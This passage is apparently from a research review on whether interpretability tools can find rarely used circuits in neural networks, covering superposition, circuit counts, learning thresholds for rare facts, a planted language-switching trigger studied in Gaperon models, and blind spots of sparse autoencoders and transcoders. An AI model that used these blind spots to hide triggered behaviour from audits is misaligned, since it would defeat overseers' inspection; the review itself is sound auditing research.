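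The contrastive result also held in five other models from different developers. It held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layer, the threshold, the measure of the response or the source of the text, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. They tested the sparse-autoencoder directions only in Gemma. As they rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

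The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions has to be only 5% larger than a push along one to end the plateau. Real interference would involve many more directions. If the same formula applied to 1,000 perpendicular feature directions, noise spread evenly over them would have to be about 1.6 times as large as a single feature at p = 2.3, and about 3.2 times as large at p = 3.

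The true exponent could be higher, because contrastive directions probably match the model's features only roughly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in a toy network that removes noise from a list of features and has 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as its 1,024 neurons. They wired it at random and adjusted only a few overall settings instead of training the weights. The exponent p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for language models, along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

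This shows that the method can detect error correction when it is present. It also means that an exponent of 2.3 could come from either strong filtering measured along imprecise directions or weak filtering measured along accurate ones.

### Other ways to get the same exponent

An exponent above 2 suggests that the model has something like a separate threshold for each direction, but it doesn't show that these directions share neurons. A network without superposition can also have a high exponent if it gives each feature its own neuron, such as ReLU(x₁ − 1) and ReLU(x₂ − 1). Small pushes have no effect, and a mixture gets through only when x₁ or x₂ exceeds 1, so the boundary is a square and p is as large as possible. A model with thousands of dimensions could easily treat 33 contrastive directions this way. Computation in superposition requires error correction, but other designs can also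 produce error correction.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that plateaus may reflect broad basins of attraction, regions where the layers draw activations together. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found such basins in several models with seven or eight billion parameters. They traced circles through activation space and measured where the layers stretched or compressed them. Pairs of natural activations lay in separate basins with a stretched region between them, whereas artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one basin.

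Natural activation vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer, but many of the artificial ones shrank at first. After more layers, the artificial vectors' growth approached that of natural activations. This is more direct evidence of error correction than a plateau, because it suggests the layers move unnatural activations towards natural regions.

Some basins corresponded to broad categories. In Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers fell into different basins. Moving the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse. English, Chinese and Greek text also had separate basins. When Finlayson and colleagues steered the model from English to Chinese, they chose the strength of each push so that it ended in a basin. On general web text, 6.6% of output tokens were then not Chinese, compared with 8.2% at the best fixed strength.

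Basins could explain an exponent above 2 without any computation in superposition. If the edge of a basin is roughly flat and a contrastive direction points straight at it, a push divided between two such edges must be up to 41% longer to reach either one. This explanation fits some of the experiment's concepts, since the 33 contrastive directions include refusal and Chinese. A model could sort its inputs into broad categories like these without running more circuits than it has neurons.

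Alternatively, natural activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the model may return stray vectors to it. The model would then not need feature directions that stay the same throughout the space. A high exponent p also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

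### Common concepts and rare circuits

These experiments provide little evidence about rare circuits. Gender, tense and major languages are common concepts, and the sparse-autoencoder directions were the 33 most active in a sample of 10,000 short texts. The experiments also test individual directions rather than circuits, and a rare circuit may take only common directions as input. The payment rule needs three features at once, so pushing along one or two of them would not trigger it unless the prompt already contained the rest. Even if it ran on one of the 30 prompts, the effect would not show up in the median.

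At most, the results are evidence for a condition that would help rare circuits work. If a model suppresses mixed noise, that noise is less likely to switch on idle circuits, as it did in the rotation test.

### How evenly features share the space

The arrangement of feature directions provides another kind of evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* also measures how far the leaks between features in trained models exceed the minimum described in the previous section.

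The distance from the minimum depends on how evenly the features share the available dimensions. Each feature has a leverage h between 0 and 1, which can be thought of as its share of a dimension, and the shares add up to the number of dimensions. With the best linear reading, the total squared leak into a feature's reading is 1/h − 1. Two features with shares of 0.1 each therefore have a combined leak of 9 + 9 = 18. If their shares are 0.05 and 0.15, which add up to the same total, the combined leak is about 19 + 5.7 = 24.7.

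The paper applies this measure to 40 released weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a language model. Their leaks were between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum, while random arrangements of the same shape stayed within 0.05% of it. Sparse autoencoders trained on a copy of a model with random weights were only 0.4% to 0.7% above the minimum in all ten layers tested. The unevenness therefore reflects what the model has learned, not just how the dictionary was fitted.

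This finding about trained models is clear, but it concerns the positions of features, not the number of functions a network computes from them. The toy experiment, in which a feature took up less room as it became rarer, suggests one reason the shares are uneven. The diagnostic can't test this explanation because it uses only the weights and doesn't measure how often each feature occurs.

### Counting circuit pieces

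Testing whether a model has more circuits than neurons requires counting its circuits. When Linsefors and Bushnaq published their rotation test in 2025, Bushnaq mentioned early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent parts. A layer rarely seemed to have more circuit pieces than neurons. Bushnaq expected much wider models to have more circuits per neuron, but doubted that any real model came close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

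*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a later and more complete count. It applies parameter decomposition to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each piece of the decomposition belongs to a single weight matrix, where it reads one direction and writes to another, so a circuit may consist of several pieces. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972, of which about 205 mattered on any one token.

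The four layers had 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 pieces in use, and each layer has 3,072 neurons. Only some of these pieces work with neurons, because four of the six matrices in each layer belong to attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens. Each matrix had about 416 pieces on average and could hold 768 with all their directions at right angles, so the pieces in an average matrix did not have to overlap. The theoretical limit of one circuit per weight would be about 28 million.

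The low count was not due to a shortage of available pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many available, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. The main count used a slightly different criterion.

The true number could be higher for several reasons. One is that the method can merge circuits that share neurons. In Gibson's construction, which runs one circuit at a time, a layer of width 21 can hold 64 very small circuits in groups of eight, with each group sharing a starting point or a destination. The summed weights of each group still read from one direction and write to one direction, so the method could count eight pieces instead of 64. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merging in some decompositions, where one piece took part in two unrelated computations. They added a penalty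 that encourages the method to separate such computations.

The definition of "in use" matters even more for rare circuits. The main count includes a piece only if its average importance is above one in a million, on a scale where 1 means the model needs the piece on every token. The payment rule acts on one message in a million, and probably on only a few of that message's tokens, so the count would leave out the pieces used only by that rule, even if the model had a thousand such rules.

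The decomposition is also incomplete. When the model ran with only the pieces marked as important on each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its training. Rare computations could account for some of the lost performance. The pieces also varied between runs with different random seeds. The average similarity between a piece and its closest match in another run was only 0.28, where 1 would mean an identical direction in weight space. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in the second layer, which had the fewest pieces.

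In another result, an optimiser drastically changed the model's output by switching off a carefully chosen set of supposedly unimportant pieces. This may mean that the decomposition is flawed, but circuits in superposition could have the same effect. The small errors from idle circuits normally cancel, so if only the circuits with negative errors were switched off, the positive errors would add up.

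If the low count is roughly right for larger models too, the first premise is still true of what networks can do, but it describes few networks in practice. Models would be far from the limits in the proofs, and a shortage of neurons would not be the main reason their circuits share them. Rare circuits could still be hard to find, because they could share neurons with common circuits even in a model with plenty of neurons. Adler and colleagues' small network shared neurons between pairs even though it had two neurons for every pair.

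A low count would make it more practical to examine a model's pieces one by one, at least the common ones. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to label the 10,000 most frequently active pieces. They left out the rest because those were active too rarely to provide enough examples for a reliable label.

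## Whether training compresses, drops or reuses rare computations

The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues left unlabelled would include any rarely used circuits stored in their model. The number of such circuits in a trained network depends on what training does with a computation that would help on only a tiny fraction of inputs. Training may pack the computation into neurons that other circuits also use, as the second premise supposes. It may never produce the computation, because doing so would improve the average loss too little. Or it may add a small detector that recognizes the rare condition and feeds into circuits the network already uses for other purposes.

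The intuition behind the second premise comes from features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, calls rare features natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. But in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a feature much rarer than the rest went unrepresented. A rare circuit has a further disadvantage because it interferes with other circuits even when idle, unlike a feature that is absent from the input.

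### What a rare circuit costs its neighbours

As an invented example, suppose a circuit runs on one input in a million and lowers the loss by 1 each time, so that it lowers the average loss by 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that it shares neurons with a second circuit, and that its weights add a squared error of 0.001 to the second circuit's output whenever the second circuit runs.

| How often the second circuit runs | Average cost of the error | Average gain from the rare circuit |
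|---|---|---|
| One input in ten | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| One input in a thousand | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| One input in a million | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

A circuit that runs on one in a million inputs does a hundred times more harm than good if it shares neurons with a circuit that runs on every tenth input. If it shares them with another one-in-a-million circuit, the harm is a thousandth of the gain. Errors in different circuits add up, so sharing with a thousand circuits this rare would cancel the gain. By this estimate, rare circuits should share neurons with one another or disappear.

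Filtering out small errors could change the result. A squared error of 0.001 is an error of about 0.03, which a threshold could remove completely if the common circuit's output is either 0 or 1. The error correction that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured in language models may do some of this filtering, but nobody knows whether it is strong enough to change the result.

The calculation also leaves out competition for weights from more common circuits. It compares only finished networks, whereas training also has to find the circuit from very few examples.

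### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model's knowledge and skills come in discrete units, and that a well-trained model learns the most frequently used units first. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, a model of a given size can hold only a limited number of them and lacks the rarest.

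They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input had 100 random bits and 500 control bits. Exactly one control bit was on, and it set which three random bits mattered. The network had to determine whether an odd number of those three were on. The most common subtask appeared in about a third of the examples and the rarest in about one in 17,000.

Networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons learned more subtasks as they became wider or received more data, roughly from most to least frequent. For each subtask, networks below an approximate size failed to learn it and larger ones succeeded. This supports the idea that rare computations drop out first. But the loss on each subtask can't show whether the learned subtasks shared neurons.

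How long a rare skill takes to appear is less clear. In the simplest version of the theory, learning time is proportional to rarity, so a skill that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that this version usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. The paper's alternative, the "domino" model, implies that the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time, so rare skills would be learned sooner.

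A smooth training curve can also hide when a network learns rare computations. In a related task in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), the loss on each subtask dropped sharply, at different times for different subtasks. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop for a single subtask.

When Michaud and colleagues compared language models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell over several increases in size rather than at a single one. They take this as a sign that most predictions depend on several skills.

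*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to training that repeats the same text many times. It assumes that repetition creates no new rare skills, so the number of skills depends on the amount of distinct data as well as the number of parameters. A million company messages would contain about one example of the payment rule. Training on them a hundred times would repeat that example, which a network could memorise without learning the rule.

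### How much a model stores about rare facts

The most precise measurements of what happens to rare information come from studies of memorised facts. Work connecting memorisation to superposition dates to 2023, when Henighan and colleagues used the toy models of superposition to study overfitting, according to *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025).

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a language model can hold. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit per parameter when it presented each fact 100 times.

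These figures imply a great deal of sharing. At 2 bits per parameter, a model the size of GPT-2 Small could hold about three million of these biographies, or roughly 90 for each of its about 37,000 neurons. Models can also store facts outside these neurons, though. Models with only attention layers, and so none of these neurons, stored just as much after 1,000 presentations. After 100 presentations, their capacity was lower by a factor of more than 1.5.

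Later estimates of capacity are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter for models similar to GPT.

*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* shows more directly, in a smaller experiment, how neurons share this work. A network with one hidden layer learned a random table that gave a yes-or-no answer for every pair of input tokens. It needed about one parameter for every two answers. At that rate, a table of 100 by 100 tokens, which holds 10,000 answers, would take about 5,000 parameters, or about 25 neurons if every token has its own input. Each neuron contributes a simple pattern across the whole table, and the patterns add up to the right answers. The author's best hand-built solution stored 1.58 bits per parameter, compared with the trained network's 2, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

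Training can therefore pack many look-ups into shared neurons. But within each of these experiments, all the facts were equally common, so rare facts didn't compete with frequent ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li introduced competition between facts by mixing useful biographies with "junk". The junk made up seven-eighths of the training text and described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The model learned almost nothing about these people, but including them cut its capacity for useful facts, each presented 100 times, by a factor of 20. When the junk instead repeated the same 1,000 people, capacity didn't fall. Facts too rare to learn can therefore still interfere with learning others. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

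### Facts that training leaves out

A thousand presentations of a fact are enough for a model to learn it when the model has nothing else to learn. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that even 3,000 may not be enough when the model is also learning from other text. They trained models with 70 million parameters on a mixture of 320,000 invented biographies and text from the web.

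| Share of biographies in the training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

When biographies made up 20% of the text, Gu and colleagues extended the training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and recall was still near zero. Guessing would give about 0.4%. The model had enough capacity to store the facts, because it recalled 87% of them when biographies made up 80% of the text.

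Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model has limited capacity, and the lowest loss comes from using each unit of it where it helps most. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. Using the same capacity for web text also lowers the loss, but by less and less as the model grows. If the loss on web text falls in proportion to M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, a fact is worth storing only when its frequency exceeds a threshold of

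f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

A test with biographies that appeared at different frequencies gave an exponent of 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. By this measurement, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues found a similar relationship for real facts in several families of released models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough estimate of frequency.

These results help to show how rare a computation can be before training drops it. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn the biographies when each one came up about once in 100 million tokens. If a company's messages are about 100 tokens long, a rule that applies to one message in a million comes up equally often. Even a small model might learn such a rule if the rule lowers the loss by as much per weight as a biographical fact does. Larger models could learn much rarer rules. A model may therefore still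 learn a computation that is rare in the everyday sense, depending on the model's size and on what else it could learn with the same weights.

### Separating rare from common by loss curvature

Another line of work uses the curvature of the loss to look for memorised material in the weights of trained models. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. If a direction has curvature c on a fraction p of inputs and zero on the rest, its average curvature is pc. Weights that are rarely needed should therefore lie in directions that are almost flat on average, even if they are essential when needed.

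Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this on OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest directions from some of the weights in three layers. The original model completed nearly all of a set of memorised passages word for word. The edited model completed 3.4% of them, and its predictions on other text became somewhat worse.

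| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of facts. It fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but changed by only a few percentage points on the most common kinds, such as the largest city in a country. The ranking by frequency was approximate.

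A second experiment used an image classifier that had learned random labels for 10% of its training images. For these images, the edit reduced how often the classifier gave the memorised label from 82% to 3.5%, and increased how often it gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. The network could evidently already recognise many of these images, and the memorised labels were rare exceptions that overrode its usual procedure.

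The results suggest that rare look-ups use weight directions partly separate from those used for general reasoning. That fits the prediction that rare circuits share neurons with one another, but doesn't establish it. A single direction in weight space usually involves the weights of many neurons, so rare and common circuits could use different directions and still share neurons. Flatness may also have causes other than rarity. Arithmetic is not especially rare, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat directions could contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms.

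In an October 2026 follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues found that the separation is less general than it first appeared. They calculated curvature exactly within each layer, whereas the earlier study approximated it. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the 50,000 photographs used to train a small image classifier. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 most curved directions preserved nearly all of the accuracy on photographs but less than 30% of the accuracy on noise. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose and fell together.

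The choice of data also mattered. In a version with mislabelled photographs, the separation was clear when Bernstein and colleagues estimated curvature from only the correctly labelled images. When they included the mislabelled ones, the separation weakened in a late layer and broke down for the network as a whole. Someone searching for an unknown rare circuit wouldn't know which examples to leave out.

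### From rare facts to rare decisions

Recalling a fact may take only one step, while making a decision can take several. As the rotation test showed, errors build up from layer to layer when circuits share neurons. A rare procedure with many steps should therefore need more weights or better error correction than a rare fact, so it would be less likely to be worth keeping.

The biographies do closely resemble the payment rule in one respect, though. To recall a birthplace, the model has to respond to a rare combination of much more common parts. Gu and colleagues built each person's name from 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names. In a set of 1.28 million biographies, about 3,200 people share each first name and 1,280 share each last name, but only one person has each full name.

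Gu and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to calculate the slope of a line between two points and to find the largest of 30 numbers. As with the biographies, models abruptly failed to learn either procedure when the relevant text was too small a share of the training data or the model was too small. A model with 70 million parameters learned to find the largest number with 60% accuracy from fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than one in 10,000 training tokens. There are 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so it can't have memorised the answers.

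This is good evidence that frequency thresholds apply to procedures as well as facts. But each procedure came with a recognisable form of question, and neither required the model to detect several unrelated conditions occurring together.

Bernstein and colleagues provide some evidence that the curvature results extend beyond facts. They trained small transformers on a limited set of linear rules, which the networks had to infer from examples in the input and apply to a new case. The networks first became good at inferring new rules, then got worse as they memorised the training rules. Removing the flatter directions from one layer of neurons recovered about half of the lost ability but reduced accuracy on the memorised rules. The same edit to the adjacent attention layer only hurt performance. Memorised tasks, like memorised facts, can therefore occupy relatively flat directions, although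 none of the tasks in this experiment was rarer than the others.

### Common machinery behind a rare condition

Reusing an existing procedure takes few weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a procedure takes 10,000 weights and the network already uses it often. A separate copy for a rare situation would take another 10,000 weights, but a detector that switches on the existing procedure might take ten. The detector would then give the same benefit per weight as the copy even if its situation came up a thousand times less often. Training should therefore favour detectors that link rare conditions to common actions over rare procedures built from scratch.

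Look-ups that share an answer can save weights in a similar way. A model that has learned where the Louvre is and where Édith Piaf was born needs to recognise two different cues, but it can use the same weights to produce "Paris" for both. Thousands of seemingly separate facts may therefore involve far fewer independent circuits. This could be one reason Bushnaq and colleagues found so few circuit pieces in their small language model.

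The most direct evidence for reuse comes from Gaperon, a family of language models that switch from English to French or German after a particular three-word Latin phrase. The developers planted this harmless behaviour during training so that researchers could study it. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) that mattered most for the switch, and the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text.

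Three to six of the ten heads were the same, depending on the language and the model's size, which ranged from 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. Chance would produce almost no overlap. Lasnier and colleagues concluded that the planted phrase uses the model's existing language circuits instead of creating a new one.

A closer study of the 8-billion-parameter model, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this is only partly right. It found that many heads in the early layers combine to recognise the phrase, each contributing no more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that differs from the model's usual representation of French, and joins the processing that handles ordinary French only in the last layer. The model therefore has a new detector for the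 phrase but produces the output with shared machinery. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies the same behaviour, likewise describes the phrase as activating machinery that the model already has.

Shared attention heads are weaker evidence of reuse than shared weights would be, because two circuits can use the same head without using the same weights. The developers also chose the phrase and made sure that the models learned it, so we can infer little from the result about which rare conditions models learn without being deliberately taught them. The phrase is a distinctive cue, unlike a coincidence of three ordinary features. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful planted behaviours would also reuse existing circuits.

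If the payment rule arose in this way, only the detector for its three conditions would be rarely used. The steps that approve a request would run every day and look normal on inspection. A network could therefore contain many such rules without containing many complete circuits that are rarely used. The second premise would then be true mainly of detectors, which are small enough for training to keep even when they are rarely used.

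### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies discussed here varies how often a circuit runs while holding the frequency of its input features fixed, and checks whether the circuit shares neurons. The parity task of Michaud and colleagues comes close, because the random bits are equally common in every subtask and only the control bit varies in frequency. But the control bit is also an input feature, so a rare subtask also has a rare input.

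Gu and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters on fewer biographies while keeping the biographies' share of the text at 20%. Each first and last name appeared as often as before, but each full name appeared more often. The model recalled 1.2% of the facts when trained on 800,000 biographies and 39.8% when trained on 720,000, although each full name was only about 11% more common in the smaller set. But the smaller set also gave the model fewer facts to store, and the length of training was fixed, so the result may partly reflect slow learning. Measuring recall also doesn't show which neurons the model used for the facts.

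A cleaner experiment would change only how often features coincide. Three features that each occur on 1% of inputs can occur together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of inputs. Researchers could adapt a task from *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), which extends the parity task so that two control bits can be on at once. The network then has to compute the parity of both sets of bits combined. Researchers could make one pairing rarer without making either control bit rarer. If the two sets have no bits in common, the network could combine the two parities it already computes. It could also build a separate circuit for the pair in shared neurons, or get the pair wrong. Researchers could tell which had happened from the network's weights and errors.

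## What feature dictionaries show of a computation

An experiment like that would use a small network whose features the researchers chose. For a language model, they would have to rely on feature dictionaries, which, according to the third premise, fail to expose rarely used circuits. One possible reason is that the dictionary's training data contains too few examples that use such a circuit. The dictionary may also reproduce the network's output by a different method, or list every feature involved in the circuit but not the rule that connects them.

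### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. An encoder converts an activation vector x into a long list of numbers, one for each dictionary entry. Entry i gets the value fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), where training sets the weights eᵢ and the bias bᵢ. A decoder then multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by fᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant, to give the reconstruction x̂. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, by minimising

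‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which sums the lengths of the active entries' contributions, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder, decoder and penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads a layer's input and has to match the layer's output. The reason for this change, according to *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), is that sparse autoencoders compress the activations at one point instead of modelling what a part of the network does. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study how a circuit behaves in general and not just on one input. If entry i in one layer writes directly to entry j in a later layer, its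 contribution is fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ), where only fᵢ depends on the input. But as Shi and colleagues point out, dᵢ · eⱼ describes the transcoder, and it describes the network only as far as the transcoder imitates it.

For the payment rule, a sparse autoencoder placed before the layer that implements it could have entries for the three input features (payment, foreign language and deadline), and one placed after the layer could have an entry for "approve". If the combination of the three features has no direction of its own, neither dictionary can represent the rule. A transcoder could represent it with an entry that responds to all three features and writes to "approve".

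The loss allows rare entries. An entry that stays at zero adds nothing to either term, so it does no harm while idle, unlike a rare circuit in the network itself. Suppose a feature has strength a and overlaps with no others. Without an entry for it, the squared error is a² whenever the feature is present. With an entry of length 1, the best value is a − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)². If the feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens, the average reduction is p(a − λ/2)², which is positive however small p is, as long as a exceeds λ/2. But a real dictionary has a limited number of entries, and entries for the most common features reduce the loss most.

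### Too few examples

The training data may contain no tokens on which the circuit runs. The table shows how often a circuit that runs once in a billion tokens would appear.

| Tokens used to train the dictionary | Expected examples | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 500 million | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10 billion | 10 | Over 99.99% |

The middle row is realistic, since Shi and colleagues list two recent studies of Google's Gemma 2 2B that used 500 million tokens for each dictionary.

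A concept can appear in the data a few times and still have no entry in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues looked for entries that represented particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Common concepts nearly always had an entry, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries, meaning those that activated at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live entries, so this frequency was a little below one token in 12 million.

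By this rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live entries. The payment rule, which comes up about once in 100 million tokens, would need about 100 million, eight times as many as the largest dictionary had. Training data would probably have to grow in proportion.

The test for live entries can also miss rare circuits. Even if a dictionary learned an entry for a circuit that runs once in a billion tokens, the entry would have a 99% chance of never activating in the ten-million-token sample. Researchers would then class it as dead, along with entries that have learned nothing. In the largest dictionary, 65% of entries were classed as dead.

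A dictionary can lack entries for concepts the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. Other rare concepts might be missing because the model never learned them, since the dictionaries' training data closely resembled its own. The reconstruction may still contain information about the missing boroughs, because several entries can identify a concept together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City. Combining entries is less useful for finding a rule the network applies. Common entries can together identify a message about a foreign payment with a deadline, but they don't show whether the network treats such a message differently.

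More recent work confirms that a feature's frequency affects whether a dictionary finds it, but the dictionary's design matters too. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that tested dictionaries with 3,200 entries on artificial activations with 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, two recent designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but found only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them for the most common features. The best design in the same test found 43%.

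A larger dictionary doesn't always help either. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched dictionary entries to labels on images. One dictionary design matched the labels best with 512 entries and less well with more, while another kept improving up to about 2,048. For one rare label, birds with purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved with the matching entry showed such a bird.

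Rare entries may also be less reliable when they do appear. Shi and colleagues review a study in which researchers retrained a dictionary from a different random start. The entries that failed to reappear responded mostly to uncommon surface patterns in the text. A rare entry is therefore weak evidence of a rare circuit unless a second dictionary also contains it.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

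The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries each accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, which could leave as much as a third unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the unexplained share falls with the number of entries n roughly as

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

according to Shi and colleagues. This gives 31% for 16,000 entries and 22% for a million. If the formula holds for much larger dictionaries, which nobody has checked, the share would never fall below about 19%. Larger dictionaries also tend to make their biggest errors on the same text as smaller ones.

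Rare circuits could account for some of the unexplained variation, but we can't learn anything about them from its size. If a dictionary reconstructed nothing on the one token in 100 million where the payment rule acts, the unexplained share would typically rise by about one part in 100 million. A dictionary that explained 99.9% of the variation could still omit every circuit this rare.

The reconstruction error also measures the size of a change in the activations, not its effects. Shi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder that had 593 entries in a group centred on one direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token barely affected the model's output. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had only two entries in the same group. This training would favour a rule with serious effects on the output, but only when the rule runs,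 because the loss is still an average.

### The right output from the wrong rule

Even with plenty of data, a transcoder can predict a layer's output by a method the layer doesn't use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrated this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. The layer had two neurons per number, so it could use the exact rule, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned this rule.

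Olah then added one repeated input, which made up 5% of the data and had 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed an entry that responded specifically to this input and produced the whole answer at once. The entries for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to it. The layer itself processes this input like any other, so the new entry represents something the transcoder memorised.

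The sparsity penalty encourages the transcoder to memorise a repeated input. Under the true rule, the input activates three entries, each contributing a vector of length 1, for a total penalty of 3. A single entry for the whole pattern contributes a vector of length √3, for a penalty of about 1.73. Olah used a penalty closer to a count of active entries, so the two penalties were closer to 3 and 1. Whether the transcoder memorised the input depended on how often the input appeared multiplied by the weight of the penalty.

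Suppose, for example, that the new entry computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs. It is correct on the repeated input. If x₁ drops to 0.5, the layer outputs 0.5, 1 and 1, but the entry alone would output 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

This formula is the same as the payment rule's, so a transcoder can show a three-way rule that the network doesn't have, as well as miss one that it does. If a company's messages included thousands of copies of a standard letter asking for a foreign payment by a deadline, a transcoder trained on them might contain an entry that looked just like the rule.

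As a remedy, Olah required the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its outputs. The Jacobian describes how each output changes when each input changes slightly. On the repeated input, the true rule makes each output depend on one number, while the memorised entry makes it depend on all three. The extra requirement removed the memorised entry, although the ordinary entries remained slightly distorted.

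Olah presents these results as preliminary and doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian exactly. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the layer's Jacobian includes small effects on those other things, and a transcoder that matched it exactly would copy this interference. Matching the Jacobian would also do little for a rule that never ran in the training data. If the rule has its own neuron, that neuron is off, and small changes to the inputs usually have no effect on it. If the rule shares neurons with circuits that do run, it contributes to the Jacobian, but only as part of the interference that Olah would leave out.

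### Steps that disappear

Transcoders trained on each layer of a language model may repeat the same feature across layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its entries reads the activations at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The training loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors at all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

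*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found that cross-layer transcoders can hide intermediate steps. The study used a small network with hand-set weights and four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1. The network had to determine whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer detected the two differences, and its second layer combined them.

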